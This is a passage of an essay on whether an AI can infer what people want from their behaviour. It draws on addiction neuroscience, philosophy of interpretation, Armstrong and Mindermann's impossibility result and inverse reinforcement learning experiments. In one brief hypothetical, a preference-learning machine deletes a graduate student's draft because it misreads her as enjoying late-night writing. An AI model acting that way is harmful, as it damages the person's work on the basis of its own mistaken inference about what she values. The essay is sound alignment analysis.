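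The rats do not seem to have put up with the shocks because the stimulation felt good. About 40 per cent of them would not work for the laser on its own, yet they were nearly as attracted to the rod as the others. In an earlier version of the experiment, stimulated rats flinched at each shock just as control rats did (Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge, 2020, *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*). It seems that the shocks still hurt and the rats "wanted" them anyway.

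A researcher with a laser has an advantage over an AI that only watches, since she can change one part of the brain and leave the rest alone. But she still has to decide what she has changed. Perhaps the laser changed R, giving the rod a high value, and the rats pursued it competently, which would explain why they climbed the barrier. Or perhaps the laser changed p, disrupting the rats' choices while they valued avoiding pain as much as ever, which would fit the flinching.

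We also cannot simply label the amygdala cells "wanting", because what they do depends on the situation. Warlow and colleagues let other rats choose between sugar and cocaine, and paired the laser with one of them. By the fourth day, the rats chose the reward paired with the laser 87 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for control rats. But when the laser accompanied footshocks that the rats could not control, they became more fearful of the cues for those shocks. Pairing the laser with a dummy rod that gave no shocks did not attract the rats to the rod. The AI would therefore have to understand a much larger part of the brain before it could label the cells.

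The human evidence is less direct but supports the same conclusion. Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which suppressing people's dopamine reduced how much they wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they liked them. People with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave normal ratings to milkshakes even when they were apathetic about getting them. Some Parkinson's drugs stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45 per cent of patients on them may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble or shop. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking stayed high and stable.

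Asking people does not always reveal what they "want". In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They felt nothing from either and said both were worthless. They often insisted they had tried the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

Recent brain imaging research still takes its labels for brain activity from earlier studies. *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* (2026) reports that activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine, differed between cues for food that people went on to accept and cues for food that they declined. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex instead tracked whether juice arrived. This looks like "wanting" followed by "liking", but the researchers did not ask anyone how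 much they enjoyed the juice. They call the interpretation inferential because the link between that part of the cortex and pleasure comes from earlier studies that did ask.

The two signals may rarely diverge in healthy people. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) argues that wanting normally works through the value of the reward, and that the exceptions often involve interference with dopamine, as in addiction. If so, an AI could use either signal for most of what Anna does. It would have to choose between them for someone with an addiction, whose rationality is already in dispute.

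### Whether an addict is rational

Suppose David is addicted to cocaine and sincerely wants to stop. One evening he takes cocaine instead of having dinner with his sister. On a scale from 0 to 1, his "wanting" is 0.9 for the cocaine and 0.4 for the dinner, while his pleasure is 0.3 from the cocaine and would have been 0.5 from the dinner.

If "wanting" is David's reward function, his regret for the evening is zero. He also looks competent the rest of the time, since people with addictions are often very resourceful in finding money and a dealer. His mistake on this account was throwing away his supply last Tuesday morning, when nothing had triggered the craving, because he would "want" it very much by the evening. So even this signal does not make him fully rational, because his policy includes his attempts to quit.

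"Wanting" also changes in ways that make it an odd guide to what someone values. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026) reviews studies of animals that had received morphine or heroin. In some studies, soon after the drug stopped, the animals were less motivated to get food, and after a longer break they were more motivated, though there were exceptions. If "wanting" is the reward function, the value of food to the animal fell and then rose, but if that value stayed the same, withdrawal and its aftermath changed the planner.

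If pleasure is David's reward function, he loses 0.2 by taking the cocaine, so quitting is sensible. But by the same measure, it may be rational on many evenings for a drinker who still enjoys alcohol as much as ever to drink, even if he longs to stop. Pleasure also leaves out things people care about but will never experience. A mother may spend an afternoon on her will so that her children can keep the house, though she won't be there to enjoy the result. Whether felt pleasure could still make some preferences objectively right is a question for philosophy as well as brain science.

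The AI could instead take David's considered wish to stop as his reward function, and treat both "wanting" and pleasure as influences on how well he acts on it. Robinson and Berridge lean towards this description of addiction, arguing that the urge "distorts the mechanisms of choice", which places it in the planner. Some of their critics regard taking drugs as a choice like any other, which would place the urge in the reward function. Both sides can accept that users sometimes resist, respond to incentives and choose when to take drugs, so a better scan might not end the disagreement.

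Robinson and Berridge compare addiction with starvation, in which food captures a person's attention and becomes nearly irresistible. They also mention people born without leptin, a hormone that signals fullness, who crave food even though they are obese. In all three cases the brain amplifies "wanting". Yet few people would call a starving man irrational for thinking only about bread, and many would say that David's craving has led him astray. The amplified signal cannot explain why we judge the two men differently. We do so because we think the starving man needs the bread and David would be better off without the cocaine.

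### What a brain scan could rule out

No brain scan would rule out the degenerate pairs of planner and reward function, because these pairs only have to reproduce the person's policy. To exclude them, the AI must also require that the planner and the reward function correspond to working parts of the brain.

That requirement makes the scan much more useful. Ben's brain almost certainly has no part that stores his whole policy and awards him 1 for each action that follows it, so the pair in which he wants exactly what he does would fail the requirement. The indifferent pair would probably fail too, because changing the brain's reward signals changes what animals and people pursue. Ruling out both pairs would be more progress than a preference for simplicity made.

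An interpretation that reverses the signs is harder to rule out. We could call the "wanting" signal dread and say that the brain seeks out whatever it dreads most. To reject this, we would point to reactions such as lip-licking, which we take to show pleasure. But Robinson and Berridge compare their measure to the way parents judge whether a baby enjoys its food. The parents are surely right, and the AI would be sensible to copy them, but it would then be relying on their judgement and not on brain data alone.

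In the discussion under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, the post's author suggests looking for something more specific. When people imagine situations, they mark some outcomes as better or worse than others, and he proposes treating those marks as the components of preference. He says this gets around the impossibility result because two minds with the same policy can contain different marks. He also says it requires the normative assumption that the marks correspond to what the person really prefers.

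A critic in the same discussion thought this was the most promising approach, but said the AI would still have to work out which marks reflect the person's own preferences. A chess player who imagines her opponent's plans has to represent the capture of her own queen as a good outcome, though she does not want it to happen. The critic also doubted that neuroscience could find such marks within ten years.

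The brain may also have no separate part that holds preferences. A preference might be an observer's summary of many processes, much as "the crowd wants to leave" summarises what hundreds of people are doing. An AI could then understand every cell in Ben's brain and still have to choose how to summarise them. If it required his reward function to be a part of the brain, it might conclude that he had none. Otherwise, it could return to the pair in which he wants exactly what he does, and nothing in the scan would contradict it.

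## Whether there is a fact for the AI to get right

A verdict can fit all the evidence and still be false. An AI could call Ben fully rational without contradicting his behaviour or his brain scan, but Armstrong made the stronger claim that the AI "would not be wrong".

If the verdict means only that some compatible pair describes Ben as rational, it is true but uninformative. The dispute is about the stronger claim that the reward function in this pair matches what Ben really wants.

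There may be no fact about what Ben really wants. Different accounts of his wants would then be different ways of describing the same behaviour, and the AI would have nothing to get wrong. Or there may be a fact that Ben's behaviour cannot reveal, just as no evidence we have can show whether Julius Caesar died with an even number of hairs on his head. The AI could then be mistaken about what Ben wants, and would be "not wrong" only in the sense that it had reasoned as well as anyone could. A third possibility is that the AI's verdict fits all its data, but other people know something that shows it is false. In that case Armstrong's sentence is false.

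Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not decide between these readings. It shows that many pairs fit the policy, but to conclude that none of them is the true one, we also need the premise that nothing besides the policy could make one of them true. Armstrong chooses the first reading, saying that an agent's having certain preferences "is not a fact about the world" but a stance, an interpretation that someone adopts for some purpose. But if there is no fact about what Ben wants, his friends are not right that he wants to sleep, and an AI that called him anti-rational would not be wrong.

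### Dennett's Martians

Armstrong compares his stance with Dennett's intentional stance, and Dennett at first seemed to hold a similar view. Dennett calls a thing an intentional system if we can predict its behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and desires. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he wrote that a thing is such a system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. This suggests that a chess program might have desires relative to its opponent but none relative to an engineer who reads its code.

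*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) tried to discourage that reading. It discusses a case from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians far cleverer than us predict everything people do from physics alone. They know days ahead how the stock market will close, without thinking of anyone as wanting to buy or sell. The case raises the question of whether people have beliefs and desires only from the point of view of observers with human limitations.

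Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something "perfectly objective". Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. He could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the market would have reacted the same way. A Martian who does not see this has missed a real pattern. In another example, Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner, and asks him to buy wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon pull up and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but he has to calculate what happens at every junction along the car's route.

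For Dennett, we can choose whether to treat people as agents, but how well treating them that way works is a matter of fact. So Armstrong's AI could predict people as well as the Martians do and still have something to learn about people.

The AI would not learn that humans are fully rational. Dennett points out that even the lectern he is speaking from looks rational if we choose beliefs and desires that fit its behaviour. We could say, for example, that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He dismisses this because he already knew the lectern would do nothing, so giving it beliefs and desires predicted nothing new. The pair in which Ben wants exactly what he does has the same defect, since the AI has to know what Ben will do before it can say what he wants.

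Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a more exact test, using grids of 900 dots in which runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, apart from some random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots break the pattern, we can state the rule and name the nine exceptions at 10 bits each, which is far shorter. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of it is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. "Ben wants to sleep" might pass this test, because it also helps explain why he buys thick curtains and avoids coffee after lunch. "Ben wants exactly what he does" is no shorter than a full list of his actions, because it has to include them all.

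The test does not rule out the reversed account, in which Ben wants to avoid sleep and is bad at avoiding it, because reversing both his desire and his skill makes the description hardly any longer. To exclude it, Dennett needs another of his rules, which is that we should credit people with the desires they ought to have, such as those for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and that we need a special story before crediting them with harmful ones. This rule is sensible, but it is a normative assumption about what people should want.

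Dennett's method is to assume perfect rationality at first and then revise the assumption downwards, because "No one is perfectly rational". He therefore starts from the AI's verdict and expects observation to correct it.

### Where Dennett finds no fact

Some people are too confused for the method to give a clear answer. When someone seems to be deceiving herself or to hold contradictory beliefs, Dennett thinks there may be no fact about exactly what she believes and wants. Anna, who sets her alarm every night and ignores it every morning, could be such a case. Dennett adds that when and why there is no answer is itself an objective fact, so some interpretations are still better than others.

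In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who each interpret a woman called Ella and bet on what she will do. Both do much better than chance, but they make different mistakes, and each dismisses his own mistakes as noise. Brown may be wrong about what she orders for dinner, while Jones may be wrong about something far more serious. Dennett argues that their accounts could remain equally good in the long run, with no deeper fact that makes one of them the true account of Ella's mind.

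Brown and Jones at least make different predictions. A footnote mentions a case closer to Ben's, in which two people agree about everything a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running, and so about which of its outputs are errors. Dennett says there is no answer to the question of which program it is really running. The five accounts of Ben likewise agree about what he does every night but disagree about which nights are mistakes.

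However, Dennett thinks that radically different interpretations of a human being are hardly ever equally good. He compares a person with a thermostat. A thermostat that controls a boiler could equally well control the water level in a tank, so its internal states are barely about heat. But if it could also see people shivering, knew some geography and could shop around for fuel, it would soon be suited only to keeping a room warm.

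This shows how a richer connection with the world can settle what a state is about, but it doesn't settle whether the thermostat is for or against it. However many senses we gave it, a thermostat that wanted the room cold and always did the opposite of what it wanted would switch on the boiler at exactly the same moments as one that wanted the room warm and acted accordingly. To exclude the first description, we have to assume that things with wants generally act to satisfy them.

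### Largely rational and fully rational

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, thinks Dennett requires someone to be too rational before we can say what she wants. He criticises Dennett's reliance on what a creature ought to believe and want as an "unfortunate infatuation with idealized rationality", and wants an account of belief and desire that does without it.

Suppose a man sees a roulette wheel come up red five times and puts his rent on black. He ought to believe that black is no more likely than before, but if we credit him with that belief, his bet makes little sense. We can make sense of it by crediting him with the common mistake of thinking that black is due. Ordinary people easily attribute such mistakes to each other, but a theory that allowed only the beliefs people ought to have would rule this out.

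Cases like this count against treating rationality as a condition for having beliefs and desires, but they are weaker evidence against the AI's conclusion that people are rational. The gambler's bet is a mistake only if he wanted to keep his rent money, and the AI can interpret him as wanting to put it on black. Stich's objection depends on the assumption that we already know roughly what people want, which we usually do.

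Stich also describes Dennett's comparison of a woman called Mary with two robots. One robot has internal processes like hers and the other runs a quite different program, but all three behave alike at the level of everyday action. Dennett credits all three with the same beliefs and desires. If he is right, an AI that knows Ben's whole policy is not missing a fact inside his head that would show what he wants. Dennett therefore cannot accept the second of the three readings, on which there is a fact that behaviour cannot reveal.

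Donald Davidson requires less rationality than Dennett's ideal but insists on it more firmly. His *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) is about interpreting a speaker whose language we do not know. If she says a certain sentence whenever it rains, the sentence may mean that it is raining, or that it is dry and she is wrong every time. What she says depends on both her beliefs and the meanings of her words, so we have to work out the two together, as the AI must do with the planner and the reward function. Davidson looks for an interpretation that makes the speaker, by our own standards, "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

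Davidson holds that unless we can find someone largely rational, we have no reason to credit her with beliefs and desires at all. The anti-rational account, in which Ben hates everything he does, fails this condition completely, so Davidson would ask why we should call Ben's state hatred.

Davidson's argument does not support the fully rational account. It shows that people cannot be wrong about everything, but they could still be wrong often. If Anna makes a thousand decisions a day and goes wrong only over the alarm, she easily passes Davidson's test for being largely rational but fails Armstrong's test for being fully rational, which allows no failures.

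For Davidson, a charitable interpretation finds people consistent and also finds them pursuing things worth wanting. If only consistency mattered, the most charitable interpretation would be the pair in which Ben wants exactly what he does, since he then makes no mistakes. But that pair credits him with a separate desire for each thing he does, which leaves him with very odd desires.

The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that principles like these could produce a single answer. He argued that two manuals for translating a language could both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still disagree, with no fact to make one correct. In his example, a linguist who hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past could translate it as "rabbit" or, with changes elsewhere in the manual, as "undetached rabbit parts". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation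 and Radical Interpretation* extends the conclusion from what people mean to what they believe.

A stronger view denies that there are any such facts. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore cite a consensus that Dennett saw emerging in the 1980s, that strictly speaking there are no beliefs or desires, though we can hardly avoid talking as if there were. On that view, nothing the AI or anyone else said about what Ben wants would be wrong.

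### All the physical facts about Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what he would do in other circumstances, and asks what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis wants to know how the physical facts make these other facts true, not how anyone could discover them. He assumes that two physically identical people could not differ in what they wanted, so if the physical facts leave open what Karl wants, no further fact could settle it.

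Six principles lead from the physical facts to Karl's mind. The Rationalization Principle requires that his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does, ideally by making each action the one with the highest expected utility. The Principle of Charity requires that he believe and want roughly what we would have believed and wanted in his place, allowing for his evidence and training, which may, for instance, have taught him to like raw eel. The other four mostly concern his language. One of them, Truthfulness, requires, for example, that he and his neighbours generally want to say there is a lion only when there is one.

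The table applies the first two principles to the five accounts of Ben. The last column contains judgements that most readers will probably share.

| What Ben wants | Nights on which his choice is the best one for him | Would we want this in his place? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly what he does | All | No |
| Anything but what he does | None | No |
| Nothing | All, since no choice is better than any other | No |
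| Sleep | Half | Yes |
| To avoid sleep | Half | No |

The anti-rational account does as badly as possible on both principles, so no way of weighing them would select it. The fully rational account is harder to dismiss because it does better on the Rationalization Principle than the account Ben's friends would give. Someone who cared only about that principle might well choose it.

The principle of charity counts against the fully rational account, and so does what Ben says. If he wanted to scroll, his statement at breakfast that he never meant to stay up is false. Most of what people say when they admit to doing something they did not want to do would be false too. An interpreter could keep the account by giving "I never meant to" a different meaning, but Lewis also requires the rules of a language to be reasonably uniform and simple.

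Still, no account of Ben satisfies both principles completely. Lewis expects this to happen with some people, such as a compulsive thief, and accepts that there may then be several ways to balance the principles and no fact about which is right. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, reduces the problem by interpreting people as members of a kind. He compares people to mass-produced calculators in which a certain hardware state means that a particular number is in the memory. The state means the same thing in a faulty calculator, even if it has unusual effects there. Similarly, if a certain brain state counts as wanting to sleep in people generally, Ben wants to sleep when he is in that state, even with his phone in his hand.

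Lewis refused to believe that two quite different accounts of someone's beliefs and desires could both satisfy all the principles perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, it would only show that we had not yet found all the principles. This is more a credo, as he called it, than an argument. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not refute it, because their pairs need not satisfy any of Lewis's principles.

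Lewis takes his principles from common sense and thinks they define words like "belief" and "desire", so an AI that ignored them would mean something else by "want". But the Principle of Charity depends on what *we* would want in Karl's place. Lewis foresees the objection that this is only our opinion, and replies by asking whether we should instead go by an opinion we do not hold. That is a good reply when one human interprets another, but an AI with very different values could give the same reply and credit Karl with desires that no human would recognise. To interpret him correctly, it would have to use human values, whatever its own were.

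### Veedrac's objection

Armstrong considers this the main difficulty. He distinguishes Dennett's stance, which people adopt to predict someone, from what he calls the preference stance, which they adopt to find out what someone wants and help them get it. An AI that already predicts people perfectly doesn't need Dennett's stance, but to help them it still has to choose a version of the preference stance.

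People can treat someone as a rational agent, as economists often do, or they can use empathy and model the person on themselves, and they hardly notice that they are choosing. Armstrong thinks that empathy predicts people well because our goals, our ideas about our goals and our expectations of other people all evolved together. Empathy makes "he wants to sleep but can't put his phone down" seem simple to us. "Thor is angry" once seemed a simple explanation of lightning for the same reason, although an angry god is far more complicated than electromagnetism. Armstrong says that something without human empathy would find it simpler to assume that everyone is rational.

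Veedrac, whose comment Armstrong was answering, found it hard to believe that Armstrong meant this. Veedrac prefers a happy and meaningful life to a life of pure agony, and thinks anyone who denies this is factually wrong. This is the third reading, in which the AI's verdict fits its data but is false.

Veedrac replied that an angry god such as Thor is a complicated hypothesis only until you see him in the sky throwing lightning. After that, any other explanation needs too many coincidences. People have minds, so an observer should not treat them as programs picked at random. This is a good reason for the AI to believe that Ben has a mind. But Ben also has a mind under the fully rational account, which differs from his friends' account only in what it takes him to want.

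Armstrong still denied that "a generic outside observer" would describe people as having any specific set of preferences in an objective sense. This did not trouble him, because people can use empathy and self-reflection to define their preferences well enough in a subjective sense. The AI would need something like human empathy to do the same.

### Thermometers

Veedrac also compared preferences with temperature. We can measure temperature on many scales, and on some of them hotter things get lower numbers. Anders Celsius's original scale put boiling water at 0 and freezing water at 100, so raising the reading in a room would have meant cooling it. Some things are still objectively hotter than others. Veedrac argued that, similarly, the numbers in a reward function are a choice about how to model a person, and that the person's preferences are not subjective just because many models are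 possible.

Davidson had made a similar comparison in a passage that Dennett quotes, arguing that two ways of interpreting a person may be no more in conflict than 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius. Dennett calls the analogy flawed because two interpretations can differ in the beliefs and desires they attribute to a person, not only in how they express them.

Both points apply to Ben. The account in which he wants to avoid sleep could be the account in which he wants to sleep, written on an upside-down scale. We can find out which way up a thermometer is by putting it in hot water, and we need a similar test for a reward function. Davidson would use the principle that people generally pursue what they want, and Veedrac would look at how things feel to them. Either test would show that the anti-rational account has the scale upside down.

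However, the fully rational account and the one Ben's friends would give make different claims about him, rather than measuring the same preferences on different scales. The fully rational account gives the value 1 both to scrolling when the phone is in reach and to sleeping when it is in another room. His friends' account gives scrolling 0 and sleep 1. Two thermometers may be marked in different units, or in opposite directions, but if both work, they will match on whether two rooms are equally warm. These accounts don't match on whether scrolling and sleep have equal value, and Veedrac's comparison does not show which is true.

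Veedrac's last question was whether an observer that fully understood human feelings would still say that people have no specific preferences in an objective sense. This seems the hardest question for Armstrong. If being in agony includes disliking it, an AI that said a man in agony liked it as much as happiness would be wrong about him, however accurate its predictions were. So some claims about what people like are probably true or false in the ordinary way. But most choices aren't like a choice between happiness and agony. Ben may enjoy scrolling at one in the morning and feel terrible at seven, and an AI that knew exactly how he felt at both times would still have to decide how much each feeling counted.

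### What people would say about Ben

Even if Armstrong is right that preferences depend on a human way of seeing people, the AI could still be wrong about what someone prefers. A banknote is worth ten pounds only because people treat it that way, but a visitor who thinks it is worth five is wrong. People similarly have a shared practice of judging what others want and when they have failed to get it. The practice leaves some cases open, such as David's cocaine, but settles many others.

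An AI that predicted people perfectly would know what they would say about Ben. If it said that people are fully rational, using "rational" and "want" in their ordinary senses, it would be wrong. But the AI doesn't have to use those words in their ordinary senses. If it uses its own, it could have no false beliefs about Ben and still not care whether he gets any sleep.

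## Assumptions that let a predictor identify human error

Ben's friends say that he wants to sleep and that his phone keeps him up. An AI that knows everything Ben would do can reach the same verdict, provided it starts with some premise about what people want or how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this need with David Hume's argument that nobody can get from what is to what ought to be without a further assumption. They also express it as a formula for how well a reward function R accounts for a policy π:

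P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p

Here P(π | R, p) is 1 if the planner p turns R into π and 0 otherwise. P(p) is the probability the AI assigns to each planner before it observes any behaviour, and the left-hand side is undefined without it.

Suppose the AI considers only two planners. Both scroll whenever the phone is in reach. On other nights, one does what is best by Ben's reward function and the other does what is worst. If the AI starts by giving the first planner a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.001, then Ben's behaviour is 200 times as probable if he wants to sleep as it is if he wants to avoid sleep. That ratio comes entirely from the starting probabilities, which are a normative assumption. Researchers have tried many other such assumptions. Some fix the planner almost completely, while others leave most of it for the AI to learn.

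### Better options more often

Boltzmann rationality is the strongest premise in common use apart from perfect rationality. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it with a parameter β, which we can call precision. The probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of β times the action's value. When there are two options, A and B, this becomes

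P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

and an observer who knows how often someone chooses A can solve for the difference in value:

V_A − V_B = (1/β) ln(P(A) / P(B))

Suppose Emma takes the stairs to her office on 73 per cent of mornings and the lift on the rest. The natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so the difference in value between the stairs and the lift is about 1/β.

| Precision β | Value of the stairs minus value of the lift | Mornings on which she errs | Average regret per morning |
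|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 27% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 27% | 0.135 |
| −1 | −1 | 73% | 0.73 |

All three rows predict her choices equally well. At a precision of 1, she moderately prefers the stairs and is fairly careless. At 2, her preference is half as strong and she is twice as careful. At −1, she prefers the lift but usually takes the stairs by mistake. Her behaviour rules out only a precision of zero, at which she would choose at random.

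To learn only which mornings were mistakes, an observer can assume that β is positive, meaning that people choose better options more often than worse ones. The observer doesn't need the exact value of β. This assumption rules out the reversed account of Emma, which simplicity alone could not do.

A predictor that relies on this premise will still misread people who fail consistently, such as Anna if she really wants to run. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

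Recent systems still depend on a premise of this kind. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) describes a system in which a language model uses a description of a situation to build a model of the person in it. The language model can, for example, leave out the person's beliefs if they aren't needed. But the designers built in the assumptions that her beliefs fit what she has seen and that she acts efficiently to get what she wants.

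### A list of known biases

A designer who knows how people tend to go wrong can build those tendencies into the planner. Evans and colleagues' café program allowed for false beliefs and a bias toward rewards that come soon. It divided the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how steeply the person discounts.

Suppose a walker with k = 1 is three minutes from a doughnut shop. A doughnut is worth 6 to her and a meal at the vegetarian café is worth 16. The shortest route to the café takes six minutes and passes the doughnut shop, while a detour that avoids it takes eight.

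At the start, the doughnut is worth 6/4 = 1.5 and the café by the short route is worth 16/7, or about 2.3, so she sets off for the café. When she reaches the doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth the full 6 and the café, now three minutes away, is worth 16/4 = 4, so she goes in. If she had foreseen this, she would have taken the detour, because the café by that route is worth 16/9, or about 1.8, which is more than the doughnut's 1.5.

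An observer can therefore learn more from the route than from the destination. A walker probably wanted the café if she headed for it but ended up with a doughnut, or if she took a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. A program that allows only for random error has to treat both routes as noise.

False beliefs have a similar effect. A man who walks towards a closed noodle shop before going to the café may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. But his route is evidence about his preference only if he believed the shop was open.

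Evans and colleagues then gave the program three episodes in which the same agent went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once. The one time it chose the café, it took the detour. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, although it had gone there less often. A version that did not allow for temptation concluded that the agent preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people shown the episodes, 54 per cent thought that the agent preferred the café.

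These are narrow majorities, and the program's answer depends on its prior probabilities. The 0.59 figure rises if the designers assign very noisy behaviour a lower prior probability, because noise is the rival explanation. Two observers who agreed on the list of biases could still disagree about the café if one thought people were generally more erratic.

The other experiments show that people explain behavior in terms of temptation, at least when they know enough about the agent. In one, 120 people who had already seen the agent go to the café twice rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of what it did next. In another, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. They mentioned the agent not knowing about a shop, or liking one shop better, more often than weak will, and the program also ranked those explanations higher.

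In all three experiments, Evans and colleagues judged whether the program was right by comparing its answers with people's judgements. They needed a standard like this because the agent was a drawing on a grid, with no preferences to check against. They list finding an alternative as a priority for later work.

A program that relies on a list of biases can also misread people when the list omits a relevant one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. If the program accounts for temptation but not for overoptimistic planning, it may infer that she enjoys long nights of writing. A machine trying to help her might then delete her draft so that she could write it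 again.

### Learning how people plan

To avoid such lists, Shah and colleagues asked whether a program could learn the planner from data. They knew from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that it could not do so without assumptions, so they tried to assume as little as possible.

Their main premise is that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This rules out a planner that works one way in one maze and quite differently in the next, and with it many of the stranger decompositions, but it does not rule out the reversed one. They therefore also assumed either that people are close to rational, or that the program is given what people wanted in some of the tasks and can infer from those how they plan.

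The test used simulated people in 14-by-14 mazes, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly. Others gave in to temptation, looked only a short way ahead, or had too much or too little confidence that their moves would succeed. Each type also came in a version that made random errors. The program learned from 8,000 demonstrations and inferred the value of the squares. The researchers then measured how much of the available reward an ideal planner would collect if it relied on the inferred values.

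| What the program started from | Share of available reward, average over all types of people | Moves predicted correctly in new mazes, for people who plan perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| People plan perfectly | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| People are Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Tasks in which it knew what people wanted | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| People are close to rational, with the details learned | 86.4% | 63.6% |
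| Nothing about how rational people are | 2.6% | 72.4% |

(The predictions look poor partly because several moves are often equally good.)

The program in the last row learned the planner and the rewards together from scratch. It predicted people's moves better than any of the others, yet someone who relied on the rewards it inferred would have collected almost no reward. This is the best experimental illustration of Armstrong and Mindermann's point, because the program was an ordinary neural network and nobody had put in a degenerate pair by hand. The program in the fourth row learned in the same way, but was first trained on 7,000 simulated people who planned perfectly. That training gave it the assumption that people are roughly rational, which increased the reward collected by about 84 percentage points.

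Learning the planner also introduced errors, because the neural network could only approximate good planning. When people did plan perfectly, an exact planner that assumed near-perfect rationality recovered 98 per cent of the reward, while the learned planners recovered between 86 and 89 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximation far outweighed the gain from learning people's biases. That is true for people who make no random errors, since most of their biases barely reduced the reward the exact planner recovered. But with some of the noisy types it recovered only about 9 per cent, and its average over all types was 71.9 per cent, well below that of the learned planners.

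Researchers can easily satisfy the premise of known wants in a laboratory by paying people to reach a particular square. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to judge what a person wanted in the example tasks. Consistent planning is also a strong assumption. A person may be careful with money but bad at getting up on time, so Shah and colleagues assume consistency only across variations on the same task.

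### Counting the cost of thinking

Some apparent errors may be sensible ways to save effort. Resource rationality is the idea that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention, so we should consider how much of these a choice requires when we judge it.

Suppose Carla is buying a kettle from a shop that sells twenty. Each kettle is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1 to her. She can find out what one is worth by reading its reviews, but the time and boredom leave her worse off by 0.06. If she reads about n kettles and buys the best of them, she can expect it to be worth n/(n + 1). Subtracting 0.06 for each kettle she reads about leaves 0.44 for one kettle, 0.55 for two, 0.57 for three and 0.56 for four. If she reads about all twenty, she can expect the best to be worth 0.95, but the reading will have left her worse off by 1.2.

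If Carla has to decide beforehand how many kettles to read about, three is the best number. Once we count her time, she loses nothing by stopping there, although someone who looked only at the kettle she chose would say she had lost about 0.2 and might think her lazy.

Deriving errors from a cognitive limit has an advantage over listing biases, because we might be able to measure the limit separately. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models a person who has imperfect memory but acts sensibly on what she remembers, and gives an algorithm that infers from her behaviour how her memory works and what she currently believes. An observer might then infer that a man who walks back to check the lock on his front door is forgetful, rather than that he values the trip itself. The algorithm assumes that both the person and the observer know how the task works.

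The time and effort of thinking can also be used to excuse any behaviour. A shopper who reads about one kettle and buys it is doing the best she can if the time and effort of reading about another would amount to a loss of more than a sixth. One who reads about two is doing the best she can if the loss per kettle is between a twelfth and a sixth. If the AI may choose the size of the loss to suit the behaviour, it will always find that people are rational. To avoid this, it has to set the loss in some other way, for example by timing how long people take to read a review and finding out what else they would do with the time. Even then, it needs a premise about how much they value that time.

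Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a bolder version of the idea, in which our biases were the best use of limited brains in our ancestors' environment. This could in theory explain many biases at once. They think working it out in practice would be extremely difficult, and object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as what evolution selects for, which they are not. Craving sugar may have been an excellent policy for leaving descendants when sugar was scarce, but that does not tell us whether Carla wants the third slice of cake.

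### When the assumed model is wrong

Each of these assumptions simplifies how people behave, so each will be somewhat wrong. Their usefulness depends on whether a small error in the planner leads to only a small error in the inferred wants.

Skalse and Abate give an exact condition for an error to do no harm. Suppose an observer assumes one planner and the person actually has another. The inference is safe if the reward function the observer ends up with always ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true one. They prove that this happens exactly when the true planner behaves like the assumed planner applied to a reward function with the same ranking. (They first require that the assumed planner would give a safe answer if it were correct.)

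Emma's case illustrates the condition. If her precision is 2 and the observer assumes 1, she behaves like someone with a precision of 1 whose rewards are twice as large. Doubling every reward doesn't change their ranking, so this mistake is harmless. If her precision is −1, she behaves like someone with a precision of 1 whose rewards have the opposite sign, so the observer infers the reverse of her true ranking.

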